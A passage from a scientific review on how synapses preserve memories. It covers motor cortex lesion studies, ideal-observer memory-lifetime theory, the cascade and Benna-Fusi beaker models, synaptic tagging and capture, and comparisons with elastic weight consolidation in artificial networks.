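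When Kawai and colleagues destroyed the motor cortex after training, the rats produced the same individual movements on their first day back. Ölveczky (2015) reported in a lecture on the work, *neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, that only one of 11 rats showed a significant effect. None of the 11 rats that lost the area before training mastered the timing over tens of thousands of trials, but the 15 intact comparison rats did. Kawai and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper circuits, which then perform the skill alone.

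Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) identified part of the pathway in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*. The striatum receives signals from both the motor cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Silencing the motor cortex neurons that connect to the striatum prevented rats from learning the task but had no effect on rats that had already learned it. Silencing the thalamic neurons that connect to the striatum made trained rats go back to the simple presses typical of their species, and they could not relearn the skill. The lasting changes may therefore include synapses in the striatum, which imaging of the motor cortex would not have shown.

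Mice can show a similar shift with long practice. In *Disengagement of motor cortex from movement control during long-term learning* (2019), Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues trained mice on a forelimb task for months and found that silencing the motor cortex impaired movement in the early and middle stages but not in the late stage. According to Kogan and colleagues, motor cortex activity became more consistent as the mice improved, then became variable again after about two months, although the mice still performed like experts.

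Other movements continue to need the motor cortex. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* (2015), mice could neither start nor complete a learned reach for a food pellet while the cortex was silenced. This may be because the mice had to find an object at an exact position, whereas Kawai and colleagues' rats had to learn a time interval. The one rat that lost its skill after the lesion was also the only one that had made precise movements towards the lever, which supports this explanation. Sudden silencing may also do more harm than a lesion from which the animal has had time to recover, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because Hwang and colleagues also silenced the area temporarily and saw no effect in expert mice.

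Whether a movement depends on the motor cortex seems to have more to do with how precise or flexible it must be than with whether it is learned. Kogan and colleagues describe mice that learned to pull with a specific force. Silencing the neurons that connect the motor cortex to the spinal cord disrupted this skill but largely spared a pull that needed no fine adjustment. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) compared rats that followed changing cues with rats that practised one three-movement sequence until it was automatic. They concluded that the role of the motor cortex depends on how flexible the animal has to be.

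These findings undermine one step in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' reasoning. Spines in the motor cortex and a mouse's skill may both last for months without the spines being the reason the skill lasts. The spines could be left over from when the motor cortex was helping other circuits learn the skill, or they could help the mouse adjust the movement if conditions change.

The result of the rotarod experiment with AS-PaRac1 may still hold, because it tested a skill within about a day of training, a stage at which Hwang and colleagues found that the motor cortex was still necessary. An accelerating rod may keep the motor cortex involved for longer by continuing to demand quick corrections, but Kogan and colleagues cite evidence that rotarod running activates the area less than running on a wheel with irregularly spaced rungs.

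Yang and colleagues' claim about lifelong memory is more open to doubt, because nobody tested whether their mice still needed the motor cortex when they showed the skill at four months. The skill may not have moved out of the motor cortex, since the shift that Hwang and colleagues found came with months of continued practice, and these mice had mostly rested. Xu and colleagues' evidence is less open to this doubt, because reaching for a seed resembles the pellet task that continued to need the cortex.

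### The form of the claim that survives

Current evidence suggests that a new skill depends on recently potentiated synapses, and that a lasting one depends on enough of the relevant pattern of connections surviving in whichever circuits still perform it. The evidence does not support the strongest version of the stable-synapse claim, that each skill depends for life on a fixed set of enlarged spines in the neocortex. The stable majority of neocortical spines could provide the surviving pattern, but so could a changing population of spines that keeps restoring its overall strength. No experiment described here shows a memory surviving without any lasting pattern of synapses.

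This weakens the biological case for protecting synapses one at a time. If a unit in an artificial network has two inputs that always carry the same signal, its output depends only on the sum of their weights, w₁ + w₂. Raising one weight by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, yet elastic weight consolidation would penalise both changes because it treats each weight separately. A brain that preserves memories collectively could allow many such exchanges, because it would protect the combined effect of the synapses while leaving each one free to change.

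## Theory: why simple synapses forget quickly and how the cascade model helps

Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite mathematical models of memory storage alongside the mouse studies. In these models, if synapses have a limited range of strengths and all change easily, new memories soon overwrite old ones, and adding more synapses barely helps. Synapses that become harder to change when the same change is repeated can keep memories for much longer.

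### An observer who reads every synapse

The calculations start with N synapses that store one memory after another. Each memory is a random pattern of synapses to strengthen and synapses to weaken. Theorists pick one memory and work out how much of its pattern survives as later memories are stored. The choice of memory is arbitrary, so the result applies to all of them.

The ideal observer is a hypothetical reader who knows the strength of every synapse and the pattern that corresponds to the chosen memory. The signal is how much better the current strengths match this pattern than they would by chance. The noise is the typical size of chance matches, which come from all the other memories. Memory lifetime is the number of later memories the synapses can store before the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 1. A different threshold would change this number, but not how it depends on N.

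No real circuit can inspect its synapses one by one, so the ideal observer gives an upper limit on how long a memory could last. Even while the ratio is above 1, its size affects how easily a memory can be retrieved. Fusi (2021) explains in *Memory capacity of neural network models* that a memory with a high ratio can be retrieved from a poor cue, while one just above the threshold needs a cue very close to the original.

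### The lifetime of a memory in simple synapses

The simplest model synapse has two states, weak and strong. When storing a memory requires a synapse to change state, it does so with probability q. A memory therefore affects about qN of the N synapses.

A later memory that acts on one of these synapses sets it to weak or strong regardless of its previous state, so nothing of the earlier memory remains there. The chance that a synapse escapes one later memory is 1 − q, and the chance that it escapes t of them is (1 − q)ᵗ. For small q this is close to e^(−qt), so

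signal ≈ qN e^(−qt)

The other memories leave the synapses in random states. Random contributions from N independent synapses partly cancel, and their total typically fluctuates by about √N. Dividing the signal by this noise gives

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ q√N e^(−qt)

The ratio reaches 1 when

t ≈ ln(q√N)/q

This formula gives the following lifetimes:

| Number of synapses (N) | Chance of change (q) | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Lifetime in memories |
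|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.1 | 1,000 | 69 |
| 10¹² | 0.1 | 100,000 | 115 |
| 10⁸ | 0.001 | 10 | 2,300 |
| 10⁸ | 0.00027 | 2.7 | 3,700 |

With 10,000 times as many synapses, the network can hold only 46 more memories. The extra synapses make the initial ratio 100 times larger, but exponential decay reduces it by a factor of 100 over 46 memories.

Making the synapses less changeable helps much more, but it weakens the initial memory. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 extends the lifetime from 69 memories to about 2,300, while the initial ratio falls from 1,000 to 10. The last row of the table shows the longest lifetime possible with 10⁸ simple synapses. In general, the maximum is √N/e memories, where e is about 2.7, reached when q = e/√N. The initial ratio is then only e, however many synapses there are. Fusi and colleagues object that people's memories are vivid at first and then fade, whereas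 these memories would be barely detectable from the start.

Fusi and colleagues also used the formula to estimate how many seconds a memory would last. Two neurons that each fire about twice a second will fire within 50 milliseconds of each other by chance about once every five seconds, and such coincidences can change a synapse. If every coincidence changed the synapse, a million synapses would hold a memory for about 30 seconds, and a billion for about a minute.

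### Why earlier models missed the problem

Models from the 1980s, such as the Hopfield network, seemed to have a much larger capacity because their weights could grow without limit. Each new memory was added to the weights without removing anything, so an old memory's signal stayed constant while the noise grew. A memory's lifetime was therefore proportional to the number of synapses.

According to Fusi, the flaw emerged around 1990, when a project led by Daniel Amit was trying to build a memory network on an electronic chip. The chip's synapses had few possible states, and new memories overwrote old ones so quickly that the network could store almost nothing. Amit and Fusi (1994), in *Learning in Neural Networks with Material Synapses*, showed that the capacity of such networks can be as low as the logarithm of the number of neurons. The only solution they found was to adjust the learning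 process to the size of the network, for example by making synaptic changes rarer or having fewer neurons take part in each memory.

Real synapses have more than two strengths, but this does not remove the problem. Fusi cites an estimate of at most 26 distinguishable strengths. Having m strengths multiplies the lifetime by up to m², or 676 for 26 strengths, but the lifetime still grows only logarithmically with N. The m² gain also requires strengthening and weakening to be closely balanced. *Shannon Information Capacity of Discrete Synapses* (2008) measures stored information instead of lifetime and similarly finds that adding synapses beyond a critical number adds little capacity.

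### How the cascade model works

Fusi and colleagues kept the two strengths but gave each one a ladder of hidden states. Every state on a ladder has the same strength, but a synapse on a lower rung is less likely to switch to the other strength. The chance of switching is 1 on the top rung and halves with each rung down, except that the bottom two rungs have the same chance.

An event may switch the synapse to the opposite strength, which puts it on the top rung of the other ladder. If the synapse already has the strength the event would produce, it may instead move one rung down its current ladder. In the standard version, the two moves have the same probability from a given rung.

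Suppose a synapse begins on the third rung of the weak ladder. A strengthening event has a 1/4 chance of switching it to the top of the strong ladder, and suppose it does. A second strengthening event is certain to push the synapse down to the second rung, and a third has a 1/2 chance of pushing it to the third rung. If it does, the synapse is no stronger than it was after the first event, but a weakening event now has only a 1/4 chance of switching it back, whereas immediately after the first event it would have been certain to switch.

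If a weakening event succeeds, the synapse returns to the top of the weak ladder, where the next strengthening event will reverse the change. This reset keeps synapses from gradually getting stuck at the bottom.

Movement down a ladder is a form of metaplasticity. If spine size tracks strength alone, synapses on the top and third rungs of a ladder would look the same under a microscope, although they would differ greatly in how strongly they resist later learning.

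### Why forgetting slows down

A mixture of fast and slow synapses forgets more gradually than either kind alone. Imagine equal groups of simple synapses whose chances of change are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Each group contributes a signal proportional to q e^(−qt), so the total is proportional to

Σ q e^(−qt)

After t memories, groups with q well above 1/t have lost almost everything, while those with q well below 1/t have lost very little but recorded only a faint trace. Most of the remaining signal, which is roughly proportional to 1/t, comes from groups with q near 1/t.

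In power-law forgetting, the signal decays in proportion to a power of t, such as 1/t. Under 1/t decay, the signal halves between the 50th and the 100th later memory. With simple synapses and q = 0.1, it would shrink about 150-fold over the same interval.

Synapses in the cascade model also move between fast and slow states. In Fusi and colleagues' simulations, the signal fell roughly as t^(−3/4) until t reached the time scale of the slowest states, and then exponentially. Fusi's 2021 review gives the decay as 1/t. With N synapses, the predicted memory lifetime grows as N^(2/3) under the slower decay and as √N under the faster one. Both are much faster than the logarithmic growth for simple synapses.

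Human forgetting also tends to follow a power law, usually with an even slower decay. Fusi expects this because the memories in experiments on people, unlike those in the model, are not random and unrelated.

Adding rungs to the ladder extends the range of time scales with only a modest loss of initial signal. Synapses spread evenly over the rungs, and most of the initial signal comes from those near the top, so the signal is inversely proportional to the number of rungs. Going from 10 rungs to 15 reduces the initial signal by a third but makes the slowest rung 32 times slower. But Fusi and colleagues found that, for 100,000 synapses, 10 rungs were best, 5 were too few and 15 were too many. *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015), which presents Benna and Fusi's later model, also warns that very complex synapses may be wasteful or even harmful in small brains.

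### Comparison with simple synapses

The cascade model allows a memory to be strong at first and still last, which simple synapses do not. With 100,000 simple synapses that change at every opportunity, the initial signal-to-noise ratio is 316, but the memory is lost after about six more are stored. If the synapses change at the slower rate that maximises lifetime, the memory lasts until 116 more are stored, but the initial ratio is only 2.7. For a ten-rung cascade, Fusi and colleagues' fitted formula gives an initial ratio of about 75 and a lifetime of about 320 memories.

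Their estimates of memory lifetime in hours and days are less reliable. With one plasticity event every five seconds, they say that power-law forgetting would preserve a memory for about 14 hours in a million synapses and almost 60 days in a billion. But these figures leave out the constant in their formula, which reduces the lifetimes to a little over an hour and about four days. This is still far longer than in simple synapses, where a memory would last about a minute at most at the same rate.

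Part of the cascade's gain comes from having a range of time scales, which doesn't require metaplasticity. Fusi and colleagues compared the cascade with a mixture of simple synapses, each with its own fixed q, adjusted to match the cascade as closely as possible. The cascade did better at every size they tested because a synapse's history could affect how easily it changed. According to Fusi's later review, however, the cascade has a higher signal-to-noise ratio than a mixture, but its lifetime grows with N in the same way. A brain with some permanently fast and some permanently slow synapses would therefore get much of the same benefit.

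The result does not depend on the exact transition probabilities. Fusi and colleagues ran a search that started with random probabilities and kept changes that improved memory lifetime. The 100 runs produced many different solutions that performed about as well, some of them up to 30% better over a limited range of synapse counts. None had a longer memory lifetime than the standard cascade across the full range from 100 to 100 million synapses.

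The model also predicts that a synapse potentiated repeatedly should be harder to depress than one potentiated once to the same strength, and that after being depressed it should become easy to change again. Fusi cites a 2005 study by O'Connor, Wittenberg and Wang as evidence that synapses become more resistant to depression after a long series of potentiations. The guinea pig experiment described earlier, in which potentiation became harder to reverse over 100 minutes, supports the model less directly. In the model, time alone does not make a synapse more resistant to change, so the model would not explain the result if it depended only on time.

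Unlike elastic weight consolidation, the cascade has no measure of importance, because a synapse's resistance to change depends only on the events it has experienced. Fusi and colleagues suggest a way to favour exceptional experiences. For example, a chemical released under stress could make downward moves almost certain, so a single event would quickly drive many synapses to the lower rungs. This would protect whatever those synapses held at the time, but would not identify which of them mattered most.

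### The limit for any two-strength synapse

The cascade is one possible arrangement of hidden states. In *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) derived memory limits that apply to every synapse with two strengths and M internal states, whatever the probabilities of moving between states. A ten-rung cascade has M = 20, because it has ten states for each strength.

They first proved that the initial signal-to-noise ratio cannot exceed √N. Only a synapse that behaves exactly like a simple one with q = 1 can reach this limit, and such a synapse forgets very quickly.

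The second limit is on the area under the memory curve, the signal-to-noise ratio summed over all later times. Lahiri and Ganguli ordered the internal states by the average time a synapse takes to reach a strong state from each, and showed that replacing jumps between distant states with steps between neighbours increases the area. The best arrangement is a single chain with weak states at one end and strong states at the other, in which synapses rarely leave the two end states. If time is counted in memories, its area approaches √N(M − 1). The chain preserves old memories well but records new ones faintly, because each new memory changes the strength of few synapses.

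Together, these results limit the signal-to-noise ratio at any age. Once at least M − 1 later memories have arrived,

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √N(M − 1)/(et)

and the lifetime can be at most

√N(M − 1)/e

A simple synapse has two states (M = 2), so its limit is √N/e, the same maximum as in the earlier calculation. With 100,000 synapses and 20 states, the limit is about 2,200 memories, roughly seven times the cascade's estimated lifetime. Lifetime cannot keep growing as N^(2/3) in ever larger cascades, because the number of rungs grows only logarithmically with N and the predicted lifetime would eventually exceed the limit.

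The limit is calculated separately for each age, and no single synapse has to reach it at every age, so the gap between 320 and 2,200 does not mean that the cascade is badly designed. Lahiri and Ganguli compared the cascade with a serial model, in which the states form one chain. The serial model did better around one time scale but worse at others, while the cascade performed reasonably well over a wider range.

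For memories followed by fewer than about M later ones, they could not find any model that reached the limit, either by design or by computer search. They suspected a tighter limit applies at these ages but had not proved one.

Memories could last much longer if synapses have many internal states. Ten molecules that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, so even a small number of molecules could give a synapse many states. The Benna-Fusi model uses this idea by linking several slowly changing variables within each synapse.

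### When each memory changes few synapses

The logarithmic limit assumes that each memory requires changes in most synapses, which may not be true of large brain circuits. In sparse coding, only a small fraction f of neurons is active in each memory. If a synapse can change only when both of its neurons are active, each memory affects about f² of the synapses. With 1% of neurons active, this is about one synapse in 10,000, and forgetting slows by a factor of about 10,000.

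Sparse coding can thus give simple synapses long memory lifetimes without hidden states. Fusi reports in a review that, with very sparse memories, the memory lifetime of suitably tuned simple synapses can grow almost as the square of the number of neurons, as it does for the cascade. But sparse memories contain less information and have a weaker initial signal. The best scaling also requires the fraction of active neurons to shrink as the circuit grows, which becomes unrealistic in very large circuits. Fusi concludes that sparse coding is unlikely to be the whole solution, though it can be combined with complex synapses.

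*The Impact of Sparse Coding on Memory Lifetimes* (Elliott, 2022) found that combining sparse coding with complex synapses does not always help. When the fraction of active neurons was set to its best value, more complex synapses shortened the memory lifetime of a single neuron in every model tested. Across a population of neurons, complexity could lengthen memory lifetime if inactive neurons still fired at a low level. This happened only in the serial model and in Elliott's own model, where synapses filter out brief fluctuations before changing, and not in the cascade model.

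Elliott also argues that lifetimes based on a signal-to-noise ratio are valid only when enough synapses take part in each memory, a condition that very sparse coding can violate. An alternative is to calculate the average time before a neuron's response to the memory falls below its firing threshold. Elliott calculated this for simple synapses only, so the exact benefit of a cascade under very sparse coding remains uncertain.

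### Reading the memory without an ideal observer

A long-lasting trace is useful only if the brain can read it. *Efficient Partitioning of Memory Systems and Its Importance for Memory Consolidation* notes that the growth of lifetime with N predicted by the ideal observer also holds in more realistic networks of spiking neurons. But some networks may be unable to use the extra information in a cascade. Savin, Dayan and Lengyel (2014), in *Optimal Recall from Bounded Metaplastic Synapses*, describe earlier work in which cascade synapses stored more information than simple ones but performed just as poorly when the network had to recall a memory.

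Savin and colleagues therefore worked out how a network should recall patterns from cascade synapses. Their network received a noisy version of a stored pattern and combined it with the evidence in the synapses, taking into account how unreliable each was. This restored the cascade's advantage, as the age of the oldest pattern the network could recall grew as a power of the number of synapses per neuron, while with simple synapses it grew only logarithmically.

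The improvement also depends on the recall process, which needs inhibition that changes with the network's activity and neurons that adjust how easily they fire as their synapses change. Removing one of these adjustments caused recall to fail catastrophically. Savin and colleagues argue that the hippocampal area CA3 has the necessary features, but they did not model the neocortex.

### Memories that are related or unbalanced

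The theory also assumes that strengthening and weakening events balance. When they are unbalanced, a simple synapse with many strengths loses most of its advantage. Fusi and colleagues tested a 15-rung cascade with up to three times as many events of one kind as of the other, and its memory lifetime fell less than the simple synapse's. Adjusting the chances of moving down each ladder removed almost all of the remaining loss.

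Processes other than overwriting can also weaken a memory. *Stochastic synaptic dynamics under learning* (2025) analysed synapses that change according to the relative timing of signals from the two neurons they connect. The memory faded mainly because of homeostasis, the processes that return synapses to a normal range, and new memories contributed only indirectly. If this is also true of the brain, a theory that counts only overwriting leaves out an important cause of forgetting.

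The assumption that memories are unrelated is harder to justify. Fusi defends it by arguing that the brain may first remove whatever a new experience shares with older ones and store only what remains. Some evidence also suggests that complex synapses can work with realistic material. *Face familiarity detection with complex synapses* (Li, Stefanini and colleagues, 2023) reports that a memory system using them could recognise a large number of faces.

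Training on one task after another violates the assumption more seriously. In a random stream, later memories strengthen a given synapse about as often as they weaken it, so much of their effect cancels out. Each stage of split MNIST instead produces many related updates in a row, which can add up to a large change. Fusi attributes the forgetting to this correlation over time.

Zenke and Laborieux suggest that attempts to use the cascade model in deep networks may have had limited success because weight updates in these networks are not balanced and the training examples are related to one another. Methods such as elastic weight consolidation also store more than each synapse's current strength, but they use the extra information to estimate which weights are important for old tasks.

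## Theory: synapses with several slow variables, tags and captured proteins

The cascade model slows forgetting by making some synapses less likely to change. Later models give each synapse slow internal processes that act after a change, either restoring the old strength or making the new one last. Benna and Fusi derived such a model from the mathematics of memory lifetime. Other researchers based theirs on brain-slice experiments in which potentiation lasted only if the synapse received newly made proteins in time.

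### A synapse as a chain of beakers

Benna and Fusi explain their model in *Computational principles of biological memory* with a row of beakers joined by pipes. The liquid level in the first beaker represents the synapse's strength. Potentiation adds liquid to this beaker, and depression removes it. The other beakers represent hidden processes that affect the strength only through the pipes. Liquid flows from higher levels to lower ones, so a change in the first beaker gradually spreads along the row.

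If uₖ is the height of the liquid in beaker k above or below its resting level, then

Cₖ duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ(uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

Here Cₖ is the area of beaker k, and gₖ is the width of the pipe from beaker k to the next one. The first term is the flow in from the previous beaker, and the second is the flow out to the next. The first beaker has no predecessor, so it receives +1 for each potentiation and −1 for each depression instead. The last beaker leaks slowly into a reservoir that stays at the resting level.

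The beakers double in area along the row (1, 2, 4 and so on), while the pipes halve in width (1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on). Each beaker therefore responds about four times more slowly than the one before it.

Suppose one potentiation raises the first level by 1. After one time step, an eighth of the added liquid has flowed into the second beaker, so the first level has fallen to 0.875 and the second, in a beaker twice as wide, has risen by 0.0625. The liquid takes roughly 4ᵏ steps to reach beaker k, and by then it has spread over a total area of about 2ᵏ. The first level is then about 1/2ᵏ, or 1/√(4ᵏ), so the strength decays as 1/√t.

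If a depression lowers the liquid in the first beaker below the level in the second, liquid flows back through the pipe and the synapse partly regains its strength. The recovery is more complete when the slower beakers hold more liquid. In one simulation, a single depression after five potentiations had a long-lasting effect. After 50 potentiations, even two depressions had only a brief effect, although the synapses had about the same strength when the comparison began.

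In the beaker model, a weakening event changes the synapse's strength by the full amount and the slower variables then gradually pull it back, whereas a cascade synapse on a low rung usually keeps its strength when the event arrives. An experimenter who measured a beaker-model synapse immediately after trying to weaken it would therefore see no protection.

Like the beaker model, elastic weight consolidation pulls weights back towards earlier values. But it pulls hardest on the most important weights, whereas the pipes in the beaker model are the same for every synapse.

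### Memory lifetime in the beaker model

Benna and Fusi chose 1/√t decay because a slower power law would make synaptic strengths spread without limit. A synapse's strength is the sum of all its past changes, each reduced by a factor r(t) that depends on its age t. If the changes are random and balanced, the variance of the strength is proportional to

Σ r(t)²

With r(t) = 1/√t, this is a sum of 1/t, which grows only with the logarithm of the synapse's longest time scale, T. Strengths therefore stay within a narrow range. The signal-to-noise ratio for N synapses is then roughly

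√(N/(t ln T))

which falls to 1 when t ≈ N/ln T. If T grows in proportion to the number of synapses, the memory lifetime grows as N/log N.

| Type of synapse | Growth of memory lifetime | Growth of initial signal-to-noise ratio | Gain in lifetime from 100 times as many synapses, starting from 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, with the best fixed chance of change | √N | None | 10-fold |
| Cascade | √N to N^(2/3) | About √N | 10-fold to 22-fold |
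| Beaker chain | N/log N | About √N | About 80-fold |

Benna and Fusi estimate that a human brain with 10¹⁴ synapses could have almost ten million times the memory capacity that √N growth would allow. Like the other ideal-observer results, this is an upper limit.

The chain needs few variables. A row of identical beakers with identical pipes also gives 1/√t decay, but it would need about √N beakers for the same lifetime. Merging neighbours into ever larger beakers reduces a row of 31 to five. But if the pipes stay equal, the merged beakers settle too quickly and the signal falls as 1/t, so the pipes have to narrow. The longest time scale is about 2^(2m+1) memories for m beakers. At one new memory a minute, nine beakers would cover about a year and eleven about 16 years.

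The result requires the two-way flow. Separate variables with a suitable mix of speeds can also produce 1/√t decay, but most of them must be slow, which weakens new memories. Memory lifetime then grows only as √N, and the initial signal-to-noise ratio only as the fourth root of N.

The variables do not have to be precise. Benna and Fusi restricted each one to a few dozen levels, since a synapse contains only tens of copies of some key molecules. The slowest variable could have just two levels with almost no loss of performance. The model tolerates large errors in the sizes of beakers and pipes, but either an imbalance between potentiation and depression or extra leaks would drastically shorten memory lifetime.

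### Tags and captured proteins

In the beaker model, each synapse consolidates its changes independently. Real synapses on the same neuron share a supply of proteins, so activity at one can affect whether a change at another lasts. *State Based Model of Long-Term Potentiation and Synaptic Tagging and Capture* (Barrett, Billings and colleagues, 2009) summarises the evidence from the hippocampus. A single burst of rapid stimulation causes early-phase potentiation, which fades in about three hours. Repeated bursts cause late-phase potentiation, which lasts at least the eight hours of a typical slice experiment and can last for months in living animals. Only the late phase requires the neuron to make new proteins.

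The neuron makes many of these proteins in its cell body, which can be hundreds of micrometres from the synapse, according to the review *Synapses tagged, memories kept*. The proteins must somehow act on the right synapses among the neuron's many.

Uwe Frey and Richard Morris proposed in *Synaptic tagging and long-term potentiation* (1997) that potentiation marks a synapse with a temporary tag, which forms without new proteins. The neuron can then distribute proteins widely, because only tagged synapses capture them.

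To test this, Frey and Morris stimulated two separate inputs to the same group of neurons in hippocampal slices. A weak burst to one input normally produced only early-phase potentiation, but if the other input had already received repeated strong bursts, the same weak burst produced late-phase potentiation.

In a second experiment, they gave strong bursts to one input, added a drug that blocks protein production, and then gave strong bursts to the other input. The second input still developed late-phase potentiation, presumably by capturing proteins the neuron had made before the drug took effect. The tag disappeared in less than three hours. Later work showed that the weak burst could also come shortly before the strong ones.

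Whether a synaptic change lasts can therefore depend on what else happens to the neuron within a few hours. Ziegler and Gerstner (2011), in *Synaptic tagging and capture*, describe a behavioural version of this effect, in which exploring a new environment helps a rodent retain an otherwise weak memory. The brain can thus favour memories formed around the time of a significant event. In elastic weight consolidation, importance measures how much an earlier skill depends on a connection, whereas a tag marks only that a synapse changed recently, so a trivial change could last because a strong event happened soon afterwards.

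The protein that Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used to label spines relies on a similar process of capture.

### Models of tagging and capture

Clopath, Ziegler and colleagues (2008) turned the hypothesis into a model in *Tag-Trigger-Consolidation*. Stimulation can tag a synapse for potentiation or depression, which temporarily changes its strength. If enough of a neuron's synapses are tagged, the neuron starts to make proteins. Dopamine, which the brain releases in response to reward and novelty, lowers the number of tags required.

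The third part is a long-term variable, z, which tends to settle at 0 or 1, like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. A tag and the proteins together tilt the landscape until one valley disappears and the ball rolls into the other. Once the tag and the proteins have gone, both valleys return and the ball stays where it is. The synapse can therefore keep its strength even though the cell continually replaces the molecules in it.

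In simulations with groups of 100 synapses, a weak burst of 21 pulses increased the synapses' strength by 15%, but the increase faded within two hours. Three strong bursts of 100 pulses, ten minutes apart, increased it by about 22%, and the increase lasted until the simulation ended, at least ten hours later. When a second group received the strong bursts 30 minutes before or after the first group received the weak one, the increase lasted in both groups. A weak burst delivered two hours after the strong ones did not produce a lasting increase.

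The model also partly protects old memories. A few synapses cannot start protein production, so stimulating individual synapses does little lasting damage to a pattern that is already stable. But a later event that tags many of the same synapses for depression can start production and reverse the pattern. Training a network on a new task is closer to this second case because it changes many shared weights at once. Clopath and colleagues note that theory suggests multiple time scales can delay the loss of old memories but not prevent it. They conclude that the brain probably also needs ways to control when it learns.

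Barrett and colleagues instead gave each synapse six states, three weak and three strong. At rest, a synapse switches at random between a basic weak state and a basic strong one. A burst of rapid stimulation moves weak synapses into the basic strong state, and over the next several minutes many of them enter a tagged, early-potentiated state that lasts a few hours. If strong stimulation somewhere on the neuron makes proteins available during that time, a tagged synapse can move to a late-potentiated state that decays very slowly. The depressed states work the same way.

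All three strong states have the same strength, twice that of the weak ones, and differ only in how long they last, like the states on a ladder in the cascade model. But a cascade synapse moves to a more stable state through further events of its own, whereas in this model the move also depends on proteins whose production other synapses can trigger. Strong potentiation at one set of synapses can even make a weak depression at another set permanent. Barrett and colleagues included this effect because experiments had found it.

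*Synaptic consolidation* (Ziegler et al., 2015) presents a later model with three layers, for the synapse's strength, its tag and a longer-lasting scaffold. Information can pass between the strength and the scaffold in either direction, through the tag. Stimulation changes the strength easily, but a form of write protection makes the tag and the scaffold harder to change. The model reproduces the results of experiments on reversing potentiation in slices. It also links them to the effect of novelty on how well rats remember to avoid a place where they received a shock.

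### What consolidation does in simulated circuits

A synapse that keeps its strength is useful only if the network can still recall the memory. Zenke, Agnes and Gerstner (2015), in *Diverse synaptic plasticity mechanisms orchestrated to form and retrieve memories*, simulated a network of spiking neurons whose synapses kept changing during both learning and recall. Repeated stimuli created assemblies of strongly connected neurons. Even days after an assembly formed, a brief cue to some of its neurons could activate it and leave it active after the cue ended.

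Zenke and Laborieux describe a simulation with three stimuli, run without consolidation. The connections between neurons in an assembly survived, but those that brought in signals from outside lost most of their selectivity. The assemblies remained strong but no longer represented their stimuli. By the end, only one of the three assemblies was active, whatever the stimulus.

The cause was the network's own activity. Once an assembly could keep itself active, its neurons often fired when no matching signal was arriving from outside, and under the plasticity rule this firing weakened the incoming synapses. Consolidation prevented that weakening, so it mattered more for the input connections than for the connections that held the assembly together. Without consolidation, the memory became unusable even though no new task had overwritten it, unlike the forgetting in split MNIST. Zenke and colleagues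 also found that blocking any of the network's forms of plasticity prevented stable memory, so consolidation alone was not sufficient.

Luboeinski and Tetzlaff (2021), in *Memory consolidation and improvement by synaptic tagging and capture*, put tagging and capture into a network of 2,000 neurons modelled on the hippocampus. Three 0.1-second pulses activated 150 neurons and strengthened the connections between them. They tested recall by stimulating half of these neurons and measuring how far activity spread to the other half.

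Recall worked ten seconds after learning and was significantly better eight hours later. Part of the improvement came from the passage of time, as most of the incidental changes among the other neurons faded while the changes linked to the assembly remained. Recall itself caused a further improvement by reactivating the assembly's connections. The simulation followed only one memory, so it shows how a memory can strengthen over several hours, but not how well it would withstand later learning.

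In 2023, Li and colleagues gave the beaker model a harder task, face recognition. They showed a network a long series of faces, once each, and then tested whether it could detect if a given face was familiar. A deep network they had trained beforehand converted each image into up to 2,048 binary features. Only the synapses in the next layer, which stored these features, could change during the test.

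With up to 2,048 neurons in this layer, memory lifetime grew as the number of neurons to the power 1.78 when the test used the original picture, almost the same as for random patterns (1.79). Since the number of synapses grows as the square of the number of neurons, this is close to the theory's prediction that lifetime grows nearly linearly with the number of synapses. When the test used a different picture of the same person, the exponent was 1.53.

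Li and colleagues also compared complex and simple synapses in networks with about the same total number of variables, by removing 90% of the ten-variable synapses. Memories in the network with complex synapses still lasted 400 to 900 times as long for identical pictures, and 20 to 40 times as long for different pictures of the same person. Making the simple synapses slower extended their memories considerably, but these still didn't last as long as memories in the network with complex synapses.

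This shows that the theory can work with patterns that aren't random, but the fixed network and a further statistical step had removed most of the similarities between the faces before they reached the changing synapses. Artificial face patterns also filled most of the gaps between the real faces. Judging familiarity is easier than reproducing what was stored, because the network combines all its synapses into a single yes-or-no answer. Li and colleagues compare the storage layer to the hippocampus rather than the neocortex. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) describes a test of the same synapses in networks that learn from rewards, where successive changes are much more closely related.

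### Capacity and biological detail

Benna and Fusi derived the beaker model by starting from the forgetting curve they wanted and looking for a simple system that could produce it. They can calculate how memory lifetime grows with the number of synapses, but the calculation treats changes at different synapses as independent. In the tagging models, synapses on the same neuron share proteins that consolidate their changes together, so this assumption fails. The capacity results therefore do not automatically apply to synapses that use tagging and capture.

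The tagging models include this sharing, but they were designed to match experiments lasting hours. Barrett and colleagues, for example, chose the timing of their model's transitions to fit the data, so the close match is not independent evidence for its six states. Such models also don't explain how a synapse could hold memories on every timescale from minutes to decades. Benna and Fusi cite Ziegler and colleagues' work as evidence that a model needs at least three variables per synapse to match experiments, far fewer than the nine needed to cover a year at one memory a minute.

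Researchers have begun to connect the two approaches in network models. In *Attractor neural networks with double well synapses*, each synapse settles into one of two stable states, much like Clopath and colleagues' long-term variable. With only one time scale, storage capacity grows more slowly than the size of the network. The researchers suggest that several time scales could make the growth almost linear, though their synapses still consolidate independently. *Two-factor synaptic consolidation reconciles robustness with pruning and homeostatic scaling* simulates synapses that have more than one component and consolidate as the network replays its stored patterns.

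Benna and Fusi also proposed a direct test of their forgetting curve. An experimenter would potentiate and depress a synapse at random about 1,000 times and measure how closely its strength at one moment correlates with its strength later. In their model, this correlation should fall only with the logarithm of the delay, whereas faster forgetting would make it fall more steeply. The experiment would be difficult because potentiation and depression have to stay balanced throughout.

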